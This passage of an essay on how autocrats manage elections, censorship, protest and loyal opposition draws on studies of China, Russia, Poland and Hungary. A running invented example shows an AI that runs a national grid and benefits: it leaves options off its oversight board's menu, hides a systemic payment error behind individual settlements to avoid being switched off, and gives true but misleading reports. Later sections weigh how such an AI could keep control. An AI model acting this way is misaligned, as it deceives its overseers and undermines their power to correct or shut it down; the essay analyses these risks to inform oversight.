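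An election gives everyone who dislikes the ruler the same date on which to act. A citizen who would never protest alone may join a crowd angered by the same fraud. Army officers also watch the crowds and the results, and may remove an unpopular ruler before a revolution overthrows the officers too. In March 1982 the Guatemalan regime's chosen candidate won a presidential election, protests over alleged fraud followed, and officers seized power within weeks. Mexico's PRI held an election that July, won 74% of the presidential vote and stayed in power.

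If the ruler gets through this period, the election may help him. He knows where his opponents live, his party has had practice at mobilizing people, and some citizens and foreign governments accept him as legitimate. Knutsen and colleagues therefore modelled two effects, a danger that halves every year and a benefit that halves every eight years. In their baseline model, the change in the log odds of breakdown *t* years after an election is

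2.108 × 2^(−*t*) − 0.931 × 2^(−*t*/8).

Another of their models, which allows for differences between regions and decades, gives 2.202 and 1.407 for the two numbers. The table converts both into odds for a ruler who holds an election every five years, where 1 means the same odds as a similar regime that holds none.

| Years since the election | Baseline model | Model with regions and decades |
|---|---|---|
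| 0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Both models show a dangerous election year followed by safer ones. Over the full five years, however, elections make the ruler somewhat less safe in the first model and slightly safer in the second. Five years is a realistic interval, since it was the average gap between elections in dictatorships after the Second World War, according to *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (2017), by the same researchers.

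Cause and effect are hard to separate here as well. A regime that is already collapsing may call an election, as Argentina's generals did after losing the Falklands War. Knutsen and colleagues tried to allow for this by using waves of elections abroad, which can push a government to hold one regardless of its own condition. The short-term danger still appeared in this test and many others. The long-term benefit was much less robust, and in their simplest model it was too small to distinguish from chance.

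The danger was clearer for multiparty elections than for uncontested ones, so the elections that look most convincing are also the riskiest. A ruler can reduce the risk by choosing the date. Nygård (2020) found in *Timing Matters* that autocracies with less regular elections lasted longer, and argues that unpredictable timing makes it harder for opponents to organize. Another possible explanation is that secure rulers are freer to move the date.

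### A free vote on a prepared menu

In the invented example of the AI that runs a country's grid and benefit payments, nobody interferes with elections to the oversight board. Anyone may stand, newspapers cover the campaign, and officials count the votes honestly. After the January power cut, voters elect three critics of the system to the nine-member board.

The board then asks how to prevent another power cut, and the system drafts the options. The board can leave things as they are. It can pay for more standby power stations, which would add 4% to bills. Or it can switch the system off on 1 December, which would stop pensions for about three weeks. The critics would like to hand control back to people gradually, starting with one district in summer, but that isn't on the list, so most of them vote for the power stations.

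Schedler says an election isn't democratic if voters can choose only from a "narrow menu of state-licensed options". Here the voters chose freely among candidates, but the people they elected have restricted options. In Russia a loyal party had to sue publicly in the Supreme Court to get an anti-war list off the ballot. The AI only has to leave an option out of a document, and the board might never notice.

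Even if the board does notice, and insists on voting on a gradual handover and on an outside audit, the system can gain by choosing the order of the votes. The board's members fall into three groups of three.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the system | Keep it as it is | Audit | Handover |
| Unsure | Audit | Handover | Keep it as it is |
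| Critics | Handover | Keep it as it is | Audit |

The critics put the audit last because they expect the system to pass it and to use the result against them. All nine board members vote honestly, but the order of the votes changes the outcome. If the board first chooses between the audit and the handover, the audit wins 6–3, then loses 6–3 to keeping the system as it is. If the board first chooses between the audit and keeping the system, the audit loses, and the handover then beats keeping the system 6–3.

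Members who foresaw this could vote tactically. The handover would go on to win if the unsure group backed it in the first round. But they would need to know how the others ranked the options, and the system is more likely to have that information because it handles the board's correspondence.

Elected politicians in democracies also depend on drafts. Civil servants write most of the options ministers see and sometimes leave out ones they dislike. But a minister can ask a university, a rival department or a retired official for another opinion. On this board, a member who writes her own plan for a gradual handover has to ask the system how much disruption the plan would cause, because nobody else has the data. The system estimates two weeks of power cuts. She thinks that is far too high but can't show why, and the board rejects her plan.

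## Why would a ruler permit protest and criticism?

China's citizens can't vote the Communist Party out of power, but they protest a great deal. Sun Liping, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, estimated that in 2010 China had 180,000 "mass incidents", an official term that covers protests and riots. People also criticize officials online, often harshly. The government could stop much more of this than it does. Its reasons are unusually open to study because its censors leave traces that outsiders can count.

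### What Chinese censors delete

Chinese websites do much of the censoring themselves, since the government can fine or close a site that ignores its guidelines. Software blocks some posts or holds them for review. Human censors read what gets through and delete what they object to, usually within 24 hours.

That delay allowed King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors had read them. Their software collected about 3.7 million posts in the first half of 2011, on 85 topics ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. They checked each post repeatedly to see whether it was still there, and studied a random sample of 127,283.

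Censors deleted about 13% of all posts. A post's subject mattered less than the researchers had expected. The deletion rate was 24% for the topics they had marked beforehand as highly sensitive and 16–17% for the rest.

The event being discussed mattered much more. King and colleagues found 87 jumps in online discussion and identified the event behind each. They said an event had "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or crowd offline, concerned someone who had organized protests before, or stirred up the kind of nationalism that had led to protests before. The deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points when people were discussing one of these events, and fell slightly when they were discussing government policy or other news.

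Whether a post criticized or supported the government made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. On both sides, they deleted about 80% of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition, but only about 10% of posts about corruption, food prices and the one-child policy. A post accusing the government of Yulin city of being "shameless with greed" stayed up, while censors removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes.

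Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodized salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted many posts about it, more often on local websites than on national ones. They also deleted pornography and criticism of the censors all year.

Censors removed nearly everything about an event that might bring out a crowd, including posts that didn't call for any action. King and colleagues suggest that it is easier to judge whether an event is dangerous than to judge each post.

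Their first study couldn't count posts that software had blocked before anyone saw them. For a second study, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. They chose at random whether each post concerned a protest-related event or other news, and whether it supported or criticized the government. Writing about a protest-related event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticizing the government again made no clear difference.

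They also set up their own website in China, which no one else could use, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Software alone censored badly. It held back slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticized it, partly because people who praised a new anti-corruption policy kept using the word "corruption".

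### How far does the finding go?

The government may have asked for some of the criticism that survived. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns inviting the public to comment on policy proposals. They argue for a more cautious version of the original finding rather than rejecting it. The experiment only partly addresses this objection, because some of its comparison posts concerned scandals, such as a gang rape case involving the son of a well-known army singer, but others concerned government policies that people were already discussing widely.

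The target of the criticism may matter too. *Dilemma of Criticism*, another study of Chinese censorship, finds that attacking the Party's rule makes censorship more likely, while complaining about the government's performance doesn't. In China, then, one-party rule was closer to a reserved matter than local corruption was. Even so, King and colleagues found many uncensored posts that criticized one-party rule or mentioned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

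In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) used documents leaked from a social media company to study which users it reported to the government. They found that the company's decisions often depended more on who was posting than on what the person wrote. The Party worries about influential people outside its own ranks, and tries to recruit them, silence them or limit their audience. A study that compares posts can miss this. The accounts that King and colleagues opened for their experiment, for example, did not belong to influential people.

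Inferring what a government wants from what companies delete is also risky. China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* describes internal logs from Weibo, a microblogging site, that show the company treading a "fine line between appeasing government censors and encouraging users to keep posting". Weibo may have left some criticism up because angry users were good for its business.

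All of this evidence on deletions dates from 2011 to 2014. During those years the leadership reorganized its control of the internet and closed many channels for public debate. The political scientist Xi Chen (2020) asks whether Xi Jinping's government, which has intensified repression, is trying to close the space for every kind of popular protest. The studies therefore support a narrower claim than their titles suggest. In the early 2010s, censors were much harsher on anything that might gather a crowd than on ordinary complaints about officials and policies. A ruler's deletions are a clue to what it cares about, and people overseeing an AI could look for similar clues.

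### What can a ruler learn from a riot?

Lorentzen (2013), in *Regularizing Rioting*, uses a formal model and the Chinese case to argue that tolerating small protests about economic grievances helps a ruler learn what people are otherwise too afraid to tell him. The protests show the central government which groups are dangerously unhappy and which local officials are failing. Local officials can leave a grievance out of their reports more easily than they can hide a protest.

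For this to work, protesting has to be risky, but not too risky. Suppose a government rules 100 villages, some of which are angry enough to join a revolt because officials have seized their farmland. The government pays 40 to any village that protests, which is enough to calm an angry one. An angry village needs the money badly and would accept fines and arrests equivalent to as much as 60 to get it, while a contented village would accept no more than 40. If the punishment is equivalent to 10, all 100 villages protest, and if it is 80, none do. In either case, the government can't tell which are angry. If the punishment is 50, only the angry villages protest. Paying compensation and arresting a few of the organizers can therefore be consistent, because the payment calms the angry villages and the arrests deter contented ones from protesting for the money.

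Whether the ruler wants this arrangement depends on how many villages are angry. The numbers in the table are all invented. Each protest adds 20 to the government's losses through disruption. The expected loss from a revolt is four times the square of the number of angry villages, because they can join forces.

| Angry villages | Forbid protest and pay nobody | Tolerate protest and pay the protesters | Pay every village |
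|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 600 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| 80 | 25,600 | 4,800 | 4,000 |

The government does best by forbidding protest when 10 villages are angry, tolerating it when 30 are, and paying everyone when 80 are. Lorentzen likewise concludes that protests should be most frequent where discontent is moderate. If he is right, a rise in protests doesn't necessarily mean that people are angrier or that the regime is weaker.

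Protest can mislead a ruler, though, because a march is sometimes the result of a quarrel between politicians rather than a sign of hardship. In *The Politics of Protest in Hybrid Regimes*, Robertson (2011) uses Interior Ministry reports on strikes and protests in Russia in the late 1990s, and explains the level of protest by how people were organized, how politicians mobilized them and how members of the elite competed with one another.

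Protesters also inform each other. *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* finds that autocracies where more information is public face a higher risk of mass revolt. It argues that the risk is greatest when the economy is doing badly and everyone knows that everyone else can see it. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests why a ruler might want to hear every grievance but keep people from hearing one another's.

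*The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) presents a model in which rulers who can repress all political action do so, while those with a more moderate capacity for repression sometimes allow open opposition.

### A request with a threat attached

If protests and complaints tell the central government which officials are failing, local officials should work harder for people who threaten to make trouble. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. They posted a request from a citizen in hardship for help getting Dibao, a cash benefit for people on low incomes. They randomly added either nothing, a vague threat that people would take action together, a threat to complain to higher officials, or a statement that the writer was a loyal, long-standing Party member. They checked for replies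 10 and 20 working days later.

The percentages below come from figures that Jinwen Wu published when replicating the study.

| What the request added | Counties that replied | Counties that explained how to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 18% |
| A threat of collective action | 42% | 25% |
| A threat to tell higher officials | 40% | 23% |
| A claim of Party loyalty | 36% | 18% |

Both threats clearly raised the response rate, but the four-point difference for loyalty could be due to chance. Even the plain request was answered fairly often by international standards. According to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, American state legislators answer about 20% of constituents' messages and members of Congress about 40% on certain issues.

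Both threats may work because local officials fear their superiors will learn that something is wrong. Superiors judge local officials partly by how much protest happens in their area, and a protest is another way for superiors to learn of a problem. Officials may also want to avoid the disruption itself, and the experiment can't distinguish between these motives.

The study also measured only replies. For ethical and practical reasons, Chen and colleagues asked for information rather than money, so their results don't show whether a threat would have got anyone a larger benefit. And they tested only one kind of request, about a welfare programme that people often ask about on these forums.

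The results raise a problem for Lorentzen's argument. An official who calms a complainant quickly also keeps the complaint from reaching his superiors. If every county did this well, the central government would hear complaints mainly from counties too poor or too careless to keep people quiet, and it might mistake silence elsewhere for good government.

### Buying peace one person at a time

*The Power of Instability* (2013), by the sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang, describes three methods local officials in China use to calm people down. It is based on fieldwork among the low-level officials who deal with unrest.

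Officials manage protest in three ways. They bargain with protesters over money, paying more to those who can cause more trouble. They move disputes into petitions, mediation and the courts, where people have to follow procedures and argue about their own cases. They also use personal ties, doing favours for residents who can help them keep the neighbourhood calm.

Suppose 200 workers gather outside a factory that has closed without paying them. They may begin by demanding an independent union, which would help workers at other factories too. Once officials start offering cash, the argument turns to how much each worker should get. Some settle early because their rent is due, the crowd shrinks, and the workers stop discussing the union. But many go home with wages they would not otherwise have received. Lee and Zhang stress that people feel they can manoeuvre and bargain under this kind of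 rule, and that the bargaining takes the politics out of the dispute.

Unlike buying off a leader, this pays the followers, and the organizer may get nothing. It costs more, but it works on protests that have no leader. People can also learn from it that causing trouble gets them money.

Fieldwork like this can describe in more detail than a survey how officials handle a protest. But it can't show how many of these disputes would have grown into something larger if officials had refused to pay, and most wage disputes in democracies don't grow into anything larger either.

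### Russia's protest permits

Governments that allow marches can still refuse particular ones. In Russia during the 2010s, organizers had to notify the authorities in advance, and officials approved some protests and refused others, sometimes from the same group. Tertytchnaya's *This Rally Is Not Authorized* studied how a refusal affected public support for the protesters.

On 12 June 2017, Navalny's supporters protested against corruption in 207 places, with permits in some and without them in others. In a national survey about two weeks later, average approval of the protesters on a four-point scale was 2.7 where the local protest had a permit and 2.3 where it didn't. The gap might exist because officials refused permits where people already disliked Navalny. Tertytchnaya found no sign of this in the location of his campaign offices or in the opposition's past vote, but neither directly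 measures his popularity.

She then ran an experiment to deal with this problem. In September 2020, interviewers asked 1,605 Russians to imagine a protest in their region. The interviewers randomly varied whether the authorities had approved the protest, whether some protesters clashed with police, and whether police made arrests. About 47% supported the protest when the authorities had approved it, compared with 38% when they hadn't.

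Refusing a permit lowered approval of peaceful protesters the most. It made no difference to approval of violent protesters, whom people already liked less. It also didn't affect the views of people who disagreed that protesters must always obey the law. Everyone else seems to have treated the permit as evidence of whether the protesters were reasonable.

Refusing permits also hurt the local authorities, whose approval fell by more than the protesters' did. Tertytchnaya argues that refusals influenced opinion partly because officials approved other protests. Where officials refuse every critical march, people learn nothing about the marchers from a refusal and may see breaking the rule as the only way to complain. So a government that lets some opponents march can more easily turn the public against the rest, at least while people still respect the law.

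### Information, anger or division?

People often call tolerated protest a "safety valve", a term that combines three separate effects. A ruler may learn something from complaints. People may become less angry once they have complained. The ruler may also settle grievances separately, so that people with the same grievance never act together.

How a ruler permits criticism depends on what it wants to achieve. To gather information, it could use a private hotline, because nobody else needs to hear the complaint. To release anger, it could let people shout and then ignore them. To divide a movement, it has to give people something, and this works better if they don't know how many others have the same problem.

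Division has the most evidence behind it. Censors removed posts about events that might bring people together, county governments replied more often when someone hinted at collective action, and Lee and Zhang watched officials turn protests into bargains. However, these studies mostly show that officials try to keep people apart, and none measures how many movements failed as a result.

County governments that received a threat of collective action were about 11 percentage points more likely to post a public reply. This doesn't fit well with the idea that officials only wanted to isolate the writer, since a private reply would have done that without showing others that threats work. Perhaps officials wanted the writer's angry neighbours to see that the government was doing something.

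The evidence that rulers use protest to gather information is more indirect. County officials would have little reason to fear complaints to their superiors if the superiors ignored those complaints. Qin, Stromberg and Wu also conclude that China's government regulates social media by weighing threats to its stability against the value of information from below. But it is hard to show that the central government learned something it didn't already know, or governed better as a result.

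Neither the censorship studies nor the county experiment measured whether complaining left people calmer, so they don't show whether protest releases anger. Laboratory research gives some reason to doubt that it does. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman reported that students told to hit a punching bag while thinking about someone who had insulted them ended up angrier than students who had sat quietly. But marching is different from hitting a punching bag, and people who feel that someone has listened to them may react differently.

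### A settlement for every complaint

In the invented example, the AI that runs the grid and pays benefits starts handling complaints differently after the January power cut. Anyone whose payment is late or wrong can send it a message. It replies within a minute, apologizes, and pays the missing money the same day, plus 100 for the trouble.

In March a mistake in how the system counts part-time wages cuts the benefits of 30,000 people. They all complain and get their money. Each reply accurately discusses the claimant's own payslips and doesn't mention anyone else's. The extra payments cost 3 million. Correcting the rule would cost less, but the system would have to tell the board that it had made the same mistake 30,000 times, two months after a power cut, and the board might then switch it off.

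A county government would find this difficult because it has a limited budget and too few staff to write 30,000 careful letters, and generous payments would attract people with no real grievance. In the example of the 100 villages, the ruler had to make protest burdensome to keep such people away. The AI system can remove that burden because it can check every claim against its own records. It also detects every grievance without anyone having to march.

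The claimants' association hears about a few of the wage mistakes and calls a meeting. Twelve people come, and eleven of them already have their money. The head of the association suspects a common cause, but she can't show one from twelve cases. It is reasonable for her other members to stay home, since they asked for their benefits and got them.

At the end of the month, the board receives a report showing that the system settled every complaint within a day and that 97% of claimants were satisfied. Both figures are true. An honest system might have paid people just as quickly, but it would also have disclosed that the complaints had a single cause. When the board member who wanted a gradual handover asks whether anything went wrong in March, the system tells her about 30,000 individual errors, all now corrected.

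## When does managed opposition get out of control?

A ruler who permits a union or a party has to let it do something useful, or nobody will join. But a useful organization gains members, meeting places and practice at acting together. Officials in tsarist Russia, communist Poland and Orbán's Hungary all permitted opposition that they wrongly expected to contain. The Kremlin had similar but milder trouble with its loyal Communists after 2018.

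### A police union marches on the palace

Sergei Zubatov, who ran Moscow's secret police around 1900, believed that revolutionaries recruited workers by exploiting their grievances over pay and hours. He reasoned that if the police helped workers against their employers, the revolutionaries would have nothing to offer. From 1901 his agents set up workers' societies in several cities. In February 1902 about 50,000 Moscow workers marched peacefully to the Kremlin to honour Alexander II, the tsar who had freed the serfs.

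Factory owners complained that the police were taking the workers' side, and the finance ministry agreed with them. In the summer of 1903, organizers from one of Zubatov's groups helped start a strike that spread across Odessa. The interior minister dismissed Zubatov.

The government then tried a similar scheme in St Petersburg under an Orthodox priest, Georgy Gapon, who argued that workers would trust an organization more if the police kept their distance. His Assembly of Russian Factory and Mill Workers opened in 1904 with official approval and some police money. By the end of the year it had eleven branches, where members could drink tea, hear lectures and discuss their employers. *The Road to Bloody Sunday* (Walter Sablinsky, 1976) recounts that Gapon had secretly agreed on a political programme with a few of the workers who helped him run it.

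In December the Putilov engineering works dismissed four of the Assembly's members. The Assembly would have looked useless if it couldn't get them their jobs back, so its branches backed a strike, and within days more than 100,000 workers had joined. On 22 January 1905, Gapon led crowds towards the Winter Palace with a petition for an eight-hour day and an elected constituent assembly. Many carried icons and portraits of the tsar. Troops fired on the crowds and killed at least 130 people. Strikes spread across the empire, and in October the tsar promised an elected parliament.

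Officials had assumed they could keep wages separate from politics, and that a priest with thousands of followers would keep working for them. The Assembly was only one cause of the upheaval, since Russia was losing a war with Japan and liberals were already demanding a constitution. But the Assembly's branches gave strikers an existing network across the capital.

### Poland reserves most of the seats

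By 1988 Poland's Communist leaders needed painful economic reforms and expected people to resist them. The historian James Bjork explains in *Solidarity Comes to Power*, part of CHNM's online collection on 1989, that party reformers wanted Solidarity, the banned trade union movement, to share responsibility for the reforms instead of criticizing them from outside. In April 1989 the two sides agreed to hold an election that it seemed the party couldn't lose.

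| Seats | Number | Who could compete | Solidarity won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower house, reserved constituency seats | 264 | The party and its allies | 0 |
| Lower house, national list | 35 | Well-known government figures, unopposed | 0 |
| Lower house, open seats | 161 | Candidates from outside the ruling coalition | 161 |
| Senate | 100 | Anyone | 99 |

The candidates on the national list had no opponents, but voters could cross out their names, and each needed more than half the vote. Only two of the 35 got it, and the prime minister was among those who failed. To avoid a crisis, Solidarity let the coalition fill the other 33 seats in the second round. The Institute of National Remembrance's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism* calls this compromise a clear violation of the law.

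The party's leaders met the day after the first round. In CHNM's *Minutes No. 64 from an Expanded Meeting of the PZPR CC Secretariat*, Stanisław Ciosek says "I don't understand the reasons for the defeat" and complains that they had trusted the Church. Another leader suggests warning the public against unrest by pointing to China, whose army had just killed protesters in Beijing. The interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, reminds the others that he had warned that 65% of the lower house would not be enough, because Solidarity stood behind some of the coalition's candidates.

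Events soon proved him right. The Communist party held 173 of the 460 seats, and three small Catholic groups held 23. The coalition's majority depended on 103 members from two allied parties that had obeyed the Communists for decades. That summer these two parties sided with Solidarity, giving it 264 votes, more than the 231 it needed for a majority. In August Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister.

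The party had misjudged both the voters and its allies. *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (Kaminski 1999) shows that the party agreed to the election because it overestimated its support. According to the Institute of National Remembrance, the government's own pollsters had figures that pointed to defeat but disagreed about what they meant.

Kaminski considers another electoral law, the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates and seats follow votes more closely. At the meeting, one leader put the coalition's support at about 30%, which by a rough calculation would have given it about 48 of the 161 open seats under a proportional system. If all 48 had gone to loyal members, the party and the Catholic groups would have had 244 seats, a majority even after the other two parties deserted. The party might therefore have stayed in office, at least for a while, if it had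 estimated its unpopularity accurately and chosen this law.

### Russia's Communists choose their voters

In 2018 the Russian government announced it would raise the pension age. The Communist Party of the Russian Federation usually supported the Kremlin when it mattered, but many of its voters were pensioners or close to retirement. *Between Loyalty and Opposition* (Bondarenko, 2023) records that 41 of the party's 42 deputies voted against the bill at its second reading and that the party helped organize mass protests. In 2020 it was the only party in parliament to abstain on Vladimir Putin's main constitutional reform.

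Bondarenko explains this by what he calls "dual commitment". A loyal opposition party that obeys the ruler too often loses its members and core voters, but one that opposes him too often loses its privileges and invites repression. The Communists felt this pressure more than other loyal parties because they had about 162,000 members and nearly 14,000 local branches. Most of the benefits of cooperating went to the leaders in Moscow, and regional activists got little.

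The Kremlin had made the problem worse by effectively outlawing regional parties. Ambitious local activists, including some who didn't share the Communists' ideology, joined Communist branches instead. Navalny's movement also advised opponents of the government to vote for whichever candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. In the 2021 parliamentary election, it recommended a Communist in 137 of 225 districts.

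Armstrong, Reuter and Robertson (2020), in *Getting the opposition together*, found a similar pattern in Russian protests. Loyal parties were most likely to work with outsiders on issues that were fundamental to their own supporters, and less likely to do so where the state had co-opted them. Rewarding party leaders therefore seems to restrain them, but less so when a policy hurts their members.

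On 25 September 2021, a few days after the parliamentary election, about 400 Communists rallied in Moscow against alleged fraud. The same day, their leader, Gennady Zyuganov, met Putin and pledged his support. The authorities kept some Communists off the ballot and prosecuted others, while the party demoted two prominent figures who had partly supported Navalny's movement. The government had overestimated how much Zyuganov could deliver, but it could still use the police and courts. It had also passed its pension reform, after softening the terms for women.

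### Hungary's rules change sides

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in four consecutive elections from 2010. On 12 April 2026 it lost to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz until 2024. The official results below are from *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe. The last column shows how many of the 199 seats each party would have won under a simple proportional division.

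| Party | List vote | Seats won | Proportional seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 141 | 106 |
| Fidesz and its ally | 38.6% | 52 | 77 |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 5.6% | 6 | 11 |

Fidesz had every advantage it had built up over 16 years. It redrew constituencies in 2024 and abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025. State-funded mailings and billboards repeated its slogans. On the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together got about 65% of news airtime, while Tisza got 29%, most of it negative. Postal voters, mainly ethnic Hungarians abroad, gave Fidesz about 84% of their votes.

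Nobody knows how Fidesz would have done without these advantages. They may have kept its vote from falling further after years of high inflation and a scandal over a pardon in a child abuse case. The postal votes brought it one extra seat. But the propaganda couldn't persuade most voters that their living standards were rising, and it had to compete with a candidate who visited several villages a day.

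The rules for converting votes into seats did the most damage to Fidesz. District winners take 106 of the 199 seats. The German Marshall Fund's *Magyar Beat Orbán at His Own Electoral Game* describes a bonus called "winner compensation". A candidate who beats the runner-up by 6,000 votes adds those 6,000 to the party's national total, which decides the remaining seats. These rules favored Fidesz while it had support everywhere and its opponents were divided and concentrated in cities. Magyar built a single large party with rural support and won 96 districts. Fidesz's own rules turned the majority he would have won under a proportional system into one large enough to rewrite the constitution.

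Fidesz also misread the public. According to Brussels Signal's *What actually happened in the election* (2026), friendly pollsters predicted victory, and the party dismissed accurate polls because many came from firms linked to the opposition. The research institute Political Capital concludes in *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) that the defeat surprised even the regime's elite.

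*Beating Orbán from the Inside* (Zimelis, 2026) attributes the result mainly to Magyar's defection. An insider knows where the system is weak, and the ruler's supporters are more willing to listen to him. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas had the same advantages after leaving Mexico's ruling party, and he officially lost the 1988 election. Magyar also had a weak economy to campaign against and some protection from outside the country. When a prosecutor tried to charge him with a minor crime, the European Parliament, of which he was a member, refused to lift his immunity (Scheppele, 2026, *How Viktor Orbán Loses*).

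Hungary also had an honest vote count, and ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), a report by international observers, says voters had "genuine choice". In Levitsky and Way's terms, Hungary's elections were unfair but real. Orbán conceded on election night.

### How separate grievances become one movement

The political scientist Guillermo Trejo argues that multiparty elections under autocracy encourage waves of national protest. Opposition parties have to win votes while fighting the rules that stop them from winning. They need people to canvass, monitor polling stations and march if the ruler cheats, and protest movements can supply them. In return, a party can offer money, buses and a voice in parliament. Through these alliances, movements that began by asking for land end up demanding free elections.

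Trejo tested this on 3,553 protests in Mexico's indigenous municipalities between 1975 and 2000. After the government legalized all parties in 1977, left-wing parties looked for supporters in Las Margaritas, a poor district of Chiapas. There the Communists, who were atheists, allied with Catholic peasants who feared communism but wanted land. The district became a centre of protest. In neighbouring Altamirano, which had similar grievances and church networks but no left-wing parties until the late 1990s, protests remained occasional.

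He measured competition by the "effective number of parties", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. A party with every vote gives 1, an 80–20 split gives about 1.5, and two equal parties give 2. Protest increased greatly as the number rose from 1 to 2, but declined beyond about 2.4. Parties that could win wanted moderate voters and gave movement leaders government jobs.

Left-wing parties may have gone where people were already more willing to protest, although the comparison of neighbouring districts makes that less likely. The theory helps explain why China, with no opposition parties, can have many local protests that never join together. It also suggests that movements become dangerous slowly. Mexico's ruling party, for example, kept the presidency for 23 years after the 1977 reform.

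Discontent can also surface within days. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains that people who dislike their government hide their discontent while the opposition looks weak. A small increase in visible opposition can then bring down a government that had seemed secure.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and 50 of them will march whatever anyone else does. Another 100 will join if they see at least 60 people marching, 200 more if they see 150, and 300 more if they see 300. The rest normally stay at home. On an ordinary day, 50 people march and nobody joins them. But if a power cut makes ten of the people who normally stay at home angry enough to march, the crowd grows from 60 to 160, then 360, then 660, even though almost nobody has changed their mind about the government.

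Scheppele describes something similar in Hungary, where Magyar's rallies grew as people saw how many others wanted change. But an account like Kuran's is easier to apply after a revolt than before one, because nobody can observe the thresholds directly.

### Would an AI lose control in the same way?

The four failures share several causes, though not every cause was at work each time.

| | Ruler misread opinion | Permitted organization helped people coordinate | Leaders had followers to answer to | Elite split |
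|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1905 | Yes | Yes, through the Assembly's branches | Yes | Officials disagreed, but the army mostly obeyed |
| Poland, 1989 | Yes | Yes, through a legal campaign | Partly | Yes, allied parties left |
| Russia, after 2018 | Partly | Yes, through party branches | Yes | No |
| Hungary, 2026 | Yes | Yes, through a legal party | Less clearly | Yes, Magyar left |

The rulers lost office in Poland and Hungary, where important allies or insiders changed sides. Where the elite mostly held together, the ruler survived. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since management went wrong in all of them, and they don't show how often it goes wrong.

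**Misread opinion.** An AI would probably avoid the mistakes made in Warsaw and Budapest, where people in power discounted accurate figures, because it could compare polls without favoring the flattering ones. Predicting a sudden revolt would be harder. People may not know what they would do in a crowd they have never seen, and in the town of 1,000, a small error is enough to confuse a march of 50 with one of 660. Good information also doesn't always give a ruler a better option. Poland's leaders needed public consent to economic reform no matter how well they understood their unpopularity.

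**Coordination.** An AI could notice a growing crowd early and settle the grievance that was about to add ten people to it. It could also answer complaints one at a time, as the grid system did in March. But stopping neighbours from talking to each other would be harder without open repression. Independent news outlets also helped the opposition in Hungary. *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Review of Democracy, 2026) reports that their credibility encouraged whistleblowers inside the state to come forward. However, even a well-organized general strike would threaten an AI only while it still needed human workers.

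An AI could avoid Gapon's kind of defection by recruiting or inventing critics who have no followers, since they couldn't turn a crowd against it. But they also couldn't persuade a crowd to stay home. Officials backed Gapon because workers listened to him, which was also why he became dangerous.

**A split elite.** An AI that controlled its own machines would have no generals or ministers who could desert it, which is its biggest advantage over the rulers in these cases. It might still depend on technicians, or on other AI systems with different goals. Copies of the same system could also expose it, as happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A president or company head who ruled through an AI would still have associates, any of whom might turn against them, as Magyar did.

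A more optimistic view is that managed opposition has to be convincing, which requires real members, data or votes that people can use against the AI. This is plausible while people can still switch the AI off. If they lost that ability, the AI's mistakes about public opinion would matter much less.

### The panel calls a vote

In the invented example, the AI that runs the grid tried to make its advisory panel look important. It gave the retired engineers on the panel detailed operating data, let them send it written questions, and mailed their yearly report to every household with the electricity bill. The engineers had kept quiet about the January power cut to keep their access.

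In May the head of the claimants' association shows the engineer on the panel twelve payslips with the same mistake. The engineer asks the system, on the panel's behalf, how many people were affected in March. The system could refuse or lie, but the payslips already suggest a common fault, and if the panel caught it lying, nobody would trust the panel's approval again. It answers truthfully that 30,000 people were affected.

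The engineers discuss the answer without the system present, and discover that each had privately doubted its account of the January power cut but hadn't wanted to be the only one to speak. They put the answer and their doubts in the yearly report, along with a plan for running the grid by hand. The system had told the board that a gradual handover would mean two weeks of power cuts. The engineers estimate three days, using the panel's data.

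The system had correctly predicted what each engineer would do alone. It had paid less attention to what they might do together.

The report reaches every home in the country. The party that wants human operators back arranges meetings where engineers and claimants speak from the same platform, and asks people to write to the board. In June a board member proposes switching the system off in July, when nobody needs heating. The three critics on the board support her motion, and so does one of the three members who had been unsure, but it needs five votes to pass.

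Another unsure member says she will provide it if outside inspectors confirm the engineers' figures. The board postpones the vote until September, a few weeks before the cold weather starts, and asks the system to arrange the inspectors' visit.

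## How well can today's AI persuade, mediate and imitate opponents?

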